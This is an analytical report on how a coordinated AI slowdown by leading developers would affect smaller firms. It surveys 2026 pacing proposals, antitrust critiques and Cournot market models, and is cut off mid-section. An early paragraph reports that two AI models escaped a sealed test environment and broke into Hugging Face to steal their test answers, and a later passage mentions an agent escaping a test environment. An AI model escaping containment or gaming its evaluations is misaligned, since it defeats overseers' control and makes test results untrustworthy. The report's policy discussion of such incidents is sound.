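# How a mutual slowdown among leading AI developers would affect competition among smaller firms

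## What a mutual slowdown would restrain, and which firms count as smaller

A mutual slowdown in artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which several leading developers each limit the pace of training, research or release on condition that the others do too. The leading developers are the few companies whose models are among the most capable, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most people who favor a slowdown want time to learn how to secure and control more powerful models before anyone builds them. But many smaller firms compete with the leading developers, and many others buy their models. A slowdown would also affect both groups, and people disagree about whether smaller firms would gain or lose.

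The idea of slowing AI goes back at least to 2023. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it made little sense then. He says the models were too weak for serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause.

Two developments made the question practical in 2026. First, AI systems took over much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The company warns that the trend could end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Second, OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the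 answers to their test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the alarm that followed and reports that the US government had already begun to hold models back case by case. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another.

### The proposals of 2026

On July 28, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that more than 1,300 people eventually signed, according to the think tank IFP. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. As Nolan points out, it does not ask any company to slow down now. According to the Center for American Progress, a policy institute, the statement does not define the pacing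 mechanisms, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it.

The signatories say they are turning to government because of competition, which puts each company under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back.

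Amodei's September essay set out a plan in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would let outsiders verify a restraint but does not directly impose one. Amodei writes that some forms of the second step are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Some of the plan's supporters want an exemption from antitrust law. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably, but doubts whether the industry should police itself at all.

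Two more proposals appeared on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a federal law that combines risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general rule for pacing the frontier. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

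These proposals are all called "pacing", but they differ widely. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what the term means in operation, so opponents attack things supporters do not want and supporters promise benefits that would never arrive. This confusion also matters for the economic argument, because a delay in training would affect a smaller firm quite differently from a delay in release.

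### Training, research use, release and capability

A limit on *training runs* stops or delays the development of new models. Anthropic has tried this alone, postponing pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. While such a limit lasts, customers keep the products they have, and the leader's best model stays about as capable as it was, apart from any gains the company can still make by refining it.

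A limit on *research use* lets a company train a new model but temporarily bars it from using that model to develop the next one. This is the speed limit in Amodei's draft law. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, explains that the legal wait would apply to models significantly more capable than their predecessors, and that Anthropic's own version lets safety and security staff use the new model from the start. The limit doesn't require the company to withhold the model from customers during the wait.

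If a company produces a new frontier model every six months, a 90-day wait could stretch that interval to nine months at most, and probably less, since researchers could go on using the previous model. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the capabilities that matter most. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September to gain. A delay of 18 months could well give a smaller developer time to train a new generation of its own, whereas 12 weeks might only ease competition slightly for a quarter.

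Others want far more time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

A limit on *public release* keeps a finished model from customers. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounts that earlier in the year the heads of three leading companies each proposed outside testing before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency with power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body, with voluntary reviews at first, and Altman proposed an international forum that would certify companies and countries. Critics fear that such rules would entrench the largest firms. A company under a release limit can still use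 the new model internally, including for research, unless another rule prevents it. Its internal models then improve while its public products stay the same, so a smaller rival that measures itself against those products may be further behind than it thinks.

The OpenAI proposal would limit capability itself. Companies would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a lowest permitted score. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits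 on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the post does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A ceiling of this kind stops any firm that reaches it but lets those below keep advancing, whereas a delay sets the leaders back by some weeks or months, after which they move on as before. If the ceiling lasted long enough, several followers could catch up with the leaders, provided they could pay for the training. Amodei's fifth principle combines a ceiling and a delay. It would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capability, so a company with good safeguards might hardly slow down.

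### Joint restraint and one company's delay

As of early December 2026, no binding joint slowdown exists. In September, five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the leading companies to set up a pacing framework immediately, which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties would verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The proposals of November 30 have not been adopted. The companies have so far acted only individually, and Parekh reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

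Slowing down alone carries a different kind of risk from slowing down with rivals. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes that "a six-week delay is very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge a competitive disadvantage.

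When Anthropic alone holds back a model, customers who want the best available can go to OpenAI or Google, and probably will, so smaller firms get at most the remainder. When all the leaders hold back together, a dissatisfied customer has to wait or turn to a smaller firm. The delays of 2026 are therefore weak evidence about a mutual slowdown. Even if smaller firms gained little from Anthropic's six-week delay, they might gain a good deal from a six-week delay that applied to every firm ahead of them.

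### Which firms count as smaller

"Smaller" here refers to a firm's position in AI. Alibaba is an enormous company, but it counts as smaller because its Qwen models trail those of the leaders. Firms behind or below the leaders fall into three broad types.

Smaller developers, such as Mistral in France and Thinking Machines in the United States, train their own general models but trail the leaders in capability, revenue or computing power. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July statement and said in a personal comment that companies should start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government gets involved. So some support for a slowdown comes from outside the leading companies.

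Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models so that anyone can run and adapt them. Many of these developers are Chinese, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. Open-weight developers put pressure on prices in a way that other followers cannot, because any company with suitable hardware can offer their models to customers. This group overlaps with the previous one, since Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models.

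Application startups build products on other companies' models. For example, Harvey sells tools for lawyers, and Lovable lets people create software by describing what they want. These firms buy from the leading developers and also compete with them whenever one releases a similar product.

The same restraint can help one of these firms and hurt another. A pause in public release would help Mistral, because its rivals' products would stop improving, but it would deny Harvey a better model that it could have sold to its customers the next day. If the leaders instead agreed to wait before using a new model for research, Harvey could have that model at once. Mistral would then face a stronger competitor right away, though one that would build its next model a little later. Much also depends on which firms the rules cover. Amodei's draft would apply only to companies at or near the frontier,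 and smaller developers might or might not fall below that line.

### Two readings and four measures

Competition among smaller firms can be understood in two ways. The narrow sense is rivalry among the smaller firms themselves, for instance whether Mistral and Thinking Machines would have to fight harder for the same customers and investors. The wider sense is whether any of them could challenge the leaders. A slowdown could affect the two differently. If investors see that the leaders have stopped advancing and put all their money behind the most promising follower, the leaders face a more serious challenger, but the other followers run out of money and rivalry among smaller firms declines. Or the leaders might keep every large customer and leave many small firms competing fiercely over the rest. Most of the public argument concerns the wider sense, although the people making it often speak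 of "competition" without distinguishing the two.

This report uses four measures of competition. *Entry* is the number of new firms that start up and survive. The *margin* is the price minus the cost of supplying one more unit, so high margins usually mean that buyers have few alternatives. *Innovation* is the rate at which products get better or cheaper to make. *Market shares* show how sales divide among the firms. No single measure is enough. For example, a smaller developer's share might rise by the same amount whether its own model improved or the leaders agreed not to improve theirs.

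This is also why a firm's competitive position, its ability to win customers and profits, can improve while competition in the whole market weakens. If the two largest of a town's five bakeries agree to bake less, bread becomes scarcer and its price rises. The other three sell more loaves, earn more on each, and gain market share. Yet the townspeople pay higher prices and eat less bread, because the extra loaves from the three do not fully replace the missing ones. The smaller bakeries' success would therefore be poor evidence that the bread market had become more competitive. Higher profits might eventually attract a sixth bakery, and competition could then recover, but that depends on how much it costs to open one.

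### A market of five firms

A small numerical model makes it possible to follow such effects exactly. Economists call it a Cournot market, after the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838. Five equal firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything on offer. The more the firms produce in total, the lower the margin on each unit:

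margin = 60 − total output

Each of the five firms sells 10 units, so total output is 50 and each has a fifth of the market. At that output, the margin is 10 per unit, and each firm earns 10 × 10 = 100 before fixed costs (costs that don't depend on how much it sells).

These numbers are an equilibrium, meaning that no firm wants to change its output as long as the others keep theirs. The other four produce 40 between them, so a single firm faces these choices:

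| Its own output | Margin | Its earnings before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 96 |
| 9 | 11 | 99 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 11 | 9 | 99 |
| 12 | 8 | 96 |

If the firm sells an eleventh unit, it earns 9 on that unit. But the extra supply lowers the margin by 1 on each of the ten units it already sells, which costs it 10, so it ends up 1 worse off. If it sells only nine, it gives up the 10 it made on the tenth unit and gains 1 on each of the other nine, so it again loses 1.

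Fixed costs determine how many firms the market can support. With a sixth equal firm, each would sell about 8.6 units and earn about 73 before fixed costs. If each firm's fixed costs are 80, five firms each make a profit of 20, but a sixth would lose money and so doesn't enter. It would enter if an event raised its expected earnings above 80 and it believed the increase would last.

The model covers three of the four measures but leaves out innovation, which is a serious omission for AI. Companies in this industry compete on quality as well as quantity, and the proposals of 2026 are almost entirely about quality. None of them involves selling less of the models a company already has. A leader that postpones a training run may even have more to sell, because training a model and serving customers use the same chips. Applying the five-firm market to a slowdown therefore means treating slower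 improvement as a cut in output, with the leaders offering customers less than they otherwise would have and some of those customers going elsewhere. This comparison fits some buyers better than others. A company that sorts its e-mail with AI can easily move to a cheaper follower and may already have done so. A laboratory that needs the most capable model will stay with the leader as long as every alternative is worse, even if the leader's model has not improved for a year.

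## The case that a slowdown would protect the leaders

Critics of a mutual slowdown argue that it could help the leaders and hurt their challengers, whether or not it improved safety. If the leaders all slowed down and their customers stayed through a year without improvements, they would keep their revenue and no longer have to fear that a rival might overtake them.

The critics include officials in the Trump administration, writers who favor tougher oversight of the industry, and the head of a smaller developer. Some oppose new regulation, and some oppose letting the industry regulate itself. Others mainly oppose an antitrust exemption, a law letting competitors make agreements that competition law would otherwise forbid. A government could order a slowdown without granting an exemption, or grant an exemption without passing new safety rules, so critics can oppose an exemption or new rules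 without opposing a slowdown.

### What the critics object to

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law. He said at Georgetown University, a few days after Amodei's September essay, that companies lobbying for regulation are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when the same companies also want an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

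Ferguson is alarmed by the combination of an agreement among established firms to compete less and regulation that keeps newcomers out, and this concern makes economic sense. If established firms agree to compete less but anyone can enter the market, newcomers can win over dissatisfied customers. If regulation keeps newcomers out but the established firms still compete with each other, customers can at least choose among those firms. When both happen, customers lose both protections.

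The administration appears to share his suspicion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat" is investors' term for whatever protects a company's profits from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they don't want companies to stop discussing safety, and they propose a structure for such talks.

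David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks believes that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models. He compares any AI regulator to a DMV, the state office that licenses drivers and is notorious for its queues, and argues that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers carried on. Sacks made these remarks in August, before Amodei published his plan for a coordinated slowdown, so they concern testing and approval more than pace.

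Chilson (2025) took a similar view in testimony to Congress, urging policymakers to clear away old regulatory barriers and resist adding new ones. He also expects AI itself to strengthen competition in many industries, because it lets small teams do work that used to require large ones. If he is right, a delay in better models would do small firms some harm even if it brought no new regulation.

Aidan Gomez, by contrast, wants rules for AI. He is the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defense ministries. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay Cohere published on September 13, he writes that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is "over who writes them". He complains that a few dominant companies would set everyone's safety standards and decide how fast the technology advances. He calls this a cartel,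 a group of competitors that agree to limit competition among themselves. In The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026), he again objects to leaving safety to a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley".

Gomez has a commercial stake in the answer. Fortune (2026) reports that Cohere agreed in April to acquire the German company Aleph Alpha, creating a transatlantic company worth around $20 billion to rival the American leaders. But he doesn't oppose coordination as such. After the G7 summit in June, he said that political leaders and AI executives had largely agreed on the need for democratic countries to coordinate on standards. At the summit, the companies offered to share oversight with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends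 accepting the offer if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. Those conditions would partly meet Gomez's objection but strengthen Sacks's, since he opposes giving any regulator such power.

Gomez supports the word "cartel" with two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) needed reliable credit ratings for its rules and gave official status to three rating agencies. It published no criteria by which others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Gomez leaves out that the SEC recognized several more agencies in the meantime, which then disappeared through mergers. The three later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985, European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were so complex and so critical to safety that manufacturers needed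 control over who sold and serviced them.

Neither precedent quite fits the charge that leading developers would shut out their rivals. The SEC's barrier protected the rating agencies, not the companies whose bonds they rated. It better illustrates a risk with approved AI evaluators. If there were only three, they could charge high fees or keep a small developer waiting for months. The European exemption strengthened carmakers against dealers and independent garages rather than against other carmakers. In AI, the firms most like those garages are application startups, which build on the leaders' models.

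Karpf agrees with Sacks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that the government should enforce rules more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. He also doubts that evaluators placed inside the companies would stay independent, since many would earn far less than the engineers beside them and might hope for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. If he is right, a slowdown could restrain the leaders less than it appears to, and so leave less room for smaller firms.

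### How a freeze would preserve the ranking

Suppose the leaders agree to stop training new models for a year, and the law also stops everyone else. The company with the best model at the start still has the best model at the end, and most of its customers stay because no better one appears. The company learns from their use where its product fails and what people want from it, and their payments cover its salaries and chips. A follower that starts the year 12 months behind is still 12 months behind when it ends. It has also had another year of smaller sales, and its investors may have lost patience.

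Followers also lose the chance of a sudden leap. Suppose each new generation of models gives some follower a one-in-ten chance of taking the lead. Over two generations, the chance that someone overtakes the leader is 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19). A freeze that prevents both generations reduces this to zero while it lasts. The risk returns afterward, but by then the leader has had another year of revenue from the top position.

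A freeze most benefits whichever company is ahead when it begins. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei called for a slowdown. Its lead was recent. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025. If the whole industry had frozen at the end of 2025, Anthropic would probably have been one of the main losers.

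Yet the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX also welcomed Amodei's plan, although a freeze would have kept their companies behind Anthropic. A wish to preserve the ranking can't fully explain their support. They may believe the safety argument, or they may care more about their lead over lower-ranked firms than about their rank among the leaders.

The argument applies most directly to a complete halt in training by all developers, an option Amodei rejects. A wait before using a new model for research would slow the leaders without locking any firm into its current rank, and a cap on capability would tend to narrow the gaps between firms.

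### How safety rules could raise rivals' costs

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit. A government can help companies in ways they cannot help themselves, by subsidizing them, keeping out new competitors, suppressing substitutes for their products or holding up prices. Politicians, in turn, need votes and money. A rule that costs ten million customers $5 a year each may be worth $10 million a year to each of five companies. Hardly any customer will study the rule to save $5, but each company will pay lobbyists to defend it. One of Stigler's examples was the federal board that regulated American airlines, which had not allowed a single new major carrier to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

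Sacks's charge of capture is close to this theory. But Stigler also observed that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government limited oil imports, for example, it gave small refiners larger quotas relative to their size than large refiners. His theory therefore more clearly predicts that an industry will use regulation against outsiders and customers than that its largest firms will use it against its smallest.

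*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) points out that a company can benefit by making its competitors' operations more expensive. Competitors with higher costs produce less or charge more, so the market price rises. The company gains even if its own costs rise too, as long as the price rises by more than its own cost per unit. It benefits at once, even if no one leaves the market. Predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors give up and then raises its prices to recover the money, is risky because the losses come first and the competitors may hold out.

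In a well-known example from a 1965 Supreme Court case, a coal company accused the large mine owners of agreeing with the miners' union on a wage that small mines would also have to pay. The large mines used more machinery and fewer workers per ton, so a high wage raised their costs less than it raised the small mines' costs.

Critics see a similar pattern in AI. Karpf writes that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei's five November proposals would apply to all frontier companies and that he touted Anthropic's voluntary adoption of some of them. A law requiring audits would add little to the costs of a company that already pays for them.

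The five-firm market shows when such a law pays. Recall that the margin is 60 minus total output. As firms leave, those that remain sell more and earn a higher margin:

| Firms in the market | Output of each | Margin | Earnings of each before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 225 |

Suppose now that each firm's fixed costs are 100, so that all five just break even. A new law then requires every developer to pay for security, testing and outside auditors, which raises fixed costs to 225. The five firms still earn only 100 each, so they all lose money. If one leaves, the other four earn 144 each, which is still too little. If a second leaves, the remaining three earn 225 each and break even. Total output has fallen from 50 to 45 and the margin has risen from 10 to 15, so customers pay more and get less. The three survivors still make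 no profit, because they spend all their extra earnings on compliance.

Now suppose that three of the five firms are leaders that already do much of the required work, so their fixed costs rise only to 150. The two smaller firms still face fixed costs of 225 and leave. Each leader earns 225 before fixed costs and makes a profit of 75. The higher margin brings it an extra 5 on each of the 10 units it sold before, or 50 in total, which exactly covers its additional compliance costs. The profit of 75 comes from the 5 additional units it sells, mostly to customers of the departed firms, at a margin of 15 each.

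Unequal costs also determine which firms survive. If the law raised everyone's fixed costs to 150, four firms earning 144 each could not cover them, and the three survivors would again make 75 each. But a leader would have no special reason to expect to be one of the three, so lobbying for such a law would be risky. It is much less risky when the leaders pay 150 and the smaller firms pay 225. While all five stay in the market, each leader loses 50 per period and each smaller firm loses 125. The smaller firms will run out of money first unless they have unusually generous investors.

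Some safety rules instead add to the cost of each unit, for example by requiring a developer to screen every request for misuse. Suppose such a rule costs the two smaller firms 3 per unit and the leaders nothing, because they already screen everything. Each firm's margin, before subtracting the new cost, rises from 10 to 11. Each leader sells 11 units and earns 121, up from 100. Each smaller firm sells 8 units, keeps a margin of 8 after paying for screening, and earns 64. The leaders gain before any firm leaves the market, as Salop and Scheffman predicted. They would still gain if the rule also cost them less than 2 per unit.

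### What leaders could do with the money they save

Much of the leaders' spending on better models cancels out. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each train a better model, each may end up with about the same share of customers as before. If all three stop, they keep those shares and save the money. A leader could use it to lower prices, hire more salespeople, offer discounts in exchange for long contracts, or buy startups that might have become competitors. A smaller firm outside the agreement would have no such savings and would face a richer competitor.

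But a company doesn't need savings to pay for a defense that earns back its cost, because investors will usually finance it. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Kahn, and a company with that valuation hardly needs to cancel a training run to hire more salespeople. The savings matter more for chips and experienced engineers, which are in short supply, because even a rich company can't get more of them quickly. A halt in training frees both for work on existing products.

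The amount saved also depends on the type of restraint. A limit on release saves nothing on training, since the company still builds the model. A short delay saves little if the company has already committed to paying for the data center. The argument is strongest for a long halt in training, because only then can leaders cancel large expenses or move many people to other work.

### When the argument holds

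A slowdown protects the leaders only if its rules reach smaller firms or a barrier already keeps those firms from expanding. Otherwise, it can favor the smaller firms. If the screening rule costs the three leaders 3 per unit and exempts the other two firms, each leader's earnings fall from 100 to about 72, and each smaller firm's earnings rise to about 132. Amodei says Anthropic tries to design its proposals this way, with exemptions for smaller companies. His draft law might raise costs for OpenAI or Google, but not for a developer well below the frontier.

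It is easier to argue that smaller developers already face a barrier. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that the commercial AI industry is likely to become less competitive over time, because the supply chain and the economics of building ever larger models favor established technology companies. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* emphasizes computing power, which even OpenAI and Anthropic could get enough of only by forming partnerships with cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. A small developer that can't obtain chips will not catch up during a pause, even if no rule restrains it.

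A barrier of this kind would protect the leaders from smaller firms with or without a slowdown. A slowdown would instead change the rivalry among the leaders, which may be most of the competition left in such a market. It could then mainly harm customers, including application startups, who would wait longer for better models.

The leaders would also have to keep to the agreement. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that they could, because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to join such a group and technology executives are used to cutthroat competition. (OPEC is a group of oil-exporting countries that agree to limit production.) If Meta stayed out, the leaders would be less safe than the critics suppose, but Meta might well take the customers that smaller firms had hoped to win.

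Kahn objects more generally to the fear of regulation, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. He concedes that large chains can probably comply more easily and that the rules may somewhat reduce the number of restaurants, but plenty of competition remains. The example shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, although opening a restaurant costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model. The effect on competition depends on how much the rules add to firms' existing costs. In the version of the five-firm market with fixed costs of 80, a rule that adds 15 drives no one out, because each firm was making a profit of 20. The rules would remove many competitors only if compliance costs were large compared with the cost of training, or if smaller developers were already close to failure.

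Leaders would give up revenue too. Suppose that, in the same market, better models would have attracted enough new demand to make the margin 80 minus total output instead of 60 minus total output. If the same five firms remained, each would sell about 13.3 units and make a profit of about 78 after fixed costs of 100. This is slightly more than the 75 that a leader gains when costly rules drive out two smaller firms. So if a slowdown prevents demand from growing by a third, it leaves the leaders worse off, even with fewer competitors. The leaders would be giving up less if new firms might have entered the growing market and taken some of those profits.

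A third is not much in an industry where one leader's revenue has grown more than sevenfold in less than a year. Some of that growth would continue during a slowdown, as more companies adopted existing models. But investors who valued a company at $965 billion, about 20 times its annualized revenue of $47 billion, were counting on much more growth than that. A long slowdown would put that growth at risk, but a delay of a few weeks would neither hurt nor protect the leaders much.

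The leaders' motives are harder to judge, and they matter less than the critics suggest. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern about safety is genuine but still expects his proposals to favor Anthropic. The economist Bruce Yandle described this mix of moral and commercial motives in 1983, using laws against Sunday alcohol sales as an example. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they closed the legal shops for a day. The shops lost the same sales whichever group had pushed harder. In August the investor Gavin Baker claimed to have heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Whether or not it is true, a law that exempted smaller developers would leave them free to compete, while one that imposed the same audits on everyone could drive some of them out.

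## The case that a slowdown would make room for smaller firms

Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in an August reply to Gavin Baker on X, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also cited Anthropic's recommendation that the federal government test frontier models more strictly than less advanced ones. Startups dispute that exemptions like SB 53's spare them the burden, as Frazier notes in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026).

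Amodei expects pacing to work the same way. In the version Anthropic prefers, limits would apply to the very best models and not to those catching up. In his August reply, he says this would hurt the frontier companies' business interests and help challengers, including open-weight developers. Yet in his September essay, he writes that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements are compatible if the essay is about the leaders' positions relative to each other, which a joint delay would roughly preserve, and the reply is about their lead over everyone else.

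But Amodei also argues in the August reply that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because of scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve with more computing power and data. He thinks open-weight models help only somewhat, because they shift power toward whoever has the most chips, which is roughly the same frontier companies. If he is right, smaller firms might lack the computing power to take advantage of a slowdown.

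### The fear that less careful developers would catch up

Anthropic had already predicted in February that a partial slowdown would help the firms outside it, when it explained why it would not slow down alone. Until then, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had included a promise to pause if necessary. In the revised policy, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer study how to make it safe. In a later version, Anthropic repeats the warning and says it cannot commit to unilaterally following its recommendations for the industry.

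Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another reason for the policy change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

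Amodei in August and Anthropic in February both expected other firms to gain ground from a slowdown, though Amodei welcomed those firms and Anthropic feared them. Sacks also expects unrestrained developers in China to gain, but he thinks American startups would suffer. Both outcomes are possible if the startups had to obey the rules and Chinese developers did not. In that case, though, the startups would suffer from the rules rather than from the leaders' slowdown.

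Gains by firms outside the slowdown help competition but may reduce safety. This conflict is milder in the version of a slowdown that Anthropic prefers, because a developer that is catching up only reaches capabilities the leaders already have. However, that developer may guard them less carefully. Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier.

### Three leaders cut back

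The five-firm market shows how outsiders, the firms in the market that a slowdown agreement does not bind, gain from it. The margin is again 60 minus total output. Each firm sells 10 units at a margin of 10 and earns 100 before fixed costs. Suppose three of the firms are leaders that agree to cut their output from 10 units each to 5, and the other two are outsiders.

If the outsiders did nothing, total output would fall from 50 to 35, and the margin would rise to 25. But each outsider could then earn more by selling more. An eleventh unit would bring it 24 and lower the margin by 1 on each of its other ten, for a net gain of 14. Both outsiders expand until another unit would no longer add to profit, which happens when each sells 15. Total output is then 45, and the margin is 15.

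Each outsider now earns 15 × 15 = 225, up from 100. Of the gain of 125, 50 comes from the higher margin on the 10 units it sold before, and 75 comes from the 5 extra units. Each leader earns 5 × 15 = 75, down from 100. The outsiders replaced 10 of the 15 units the leaders withdrew, so the leakage (the share of the leaders' cut that outsiders make up) is two thirds.

High earnings attract new firms. Suppose every firm, including any newcomer, has fixed costs of 100. Before the slowdown, a sixth firm would have earned about 73, too little to cover those costs, so no one entered. Now a third outsider can enter profitably, because each of the three would sell 11.25 units at a margin of 11.25 and earn about 127. A fourth would reduce each outsider's earnings to 81, so only one new firm enters. The outsiders now sell 33.75 units in total, compared with 20 before the slowdown, and leakage reaches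 about 92 percent. Each leader earns only about 56.

Leakage is close to 100 percent because an outsider with fixed costs of 100 breaks even at a margin of 10, the same margin as before the slowdown. As long as the margin stays well above 10, another firm can profit by entering.

Profit after fixed costs for each of the two original outsiders rises from zero to 125 when the leaders cut back, then falls to about 27 after the newcomer arrives. At first the outsiders are under less pressure to sell cheaply, but then they face more competition from firms like themselves. Customers gain from the newcomer because total output recovers from 45 to 48.75, nearly the original 50.

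The newcomer also has to consider what happens after the slowdown. If the leaders return to full competition and all six firms stay, each earns about 73, and the newcomer loses about 27 per period, as much as it made per period during the slowdown. Unless it can close cheaply, it needs to expect a long slowdown to justify entering. A restraint of a few weeks would probably attract no one, so the original outsiders would keep the whole gain while it lasted.

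### When joint restraint pays

The three leaders in this example earn less by slowing down, even though they cut their output by exactly as much as a single owner would. If one company bought all three and competed with the two outsiders, it would also sell 15 units and earn 225, compared with the 300 that the three earned separately. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds first drew attention to such losses in *Losses from Merger* (1980), published in final form in 1983 as *Losses From Horizontal Merger*. Their result seems odd at first because the merged company could keep producing what its parts produced before.

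Salant and colleagues explain it by splitting the change in profit into two parts. If the outsiders stayed at 10 units each, the leaders would do best to sell 20 units between them at a margin of 20, earning 400, a gain of 100. But the outsiders expand in response, and after everyone has adjusted, they sell 15 each and the leaders earn only 225. The expansion costs the leaders 175, more than the 100 they could gain by coordinating.

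The result depends on how many firms join:

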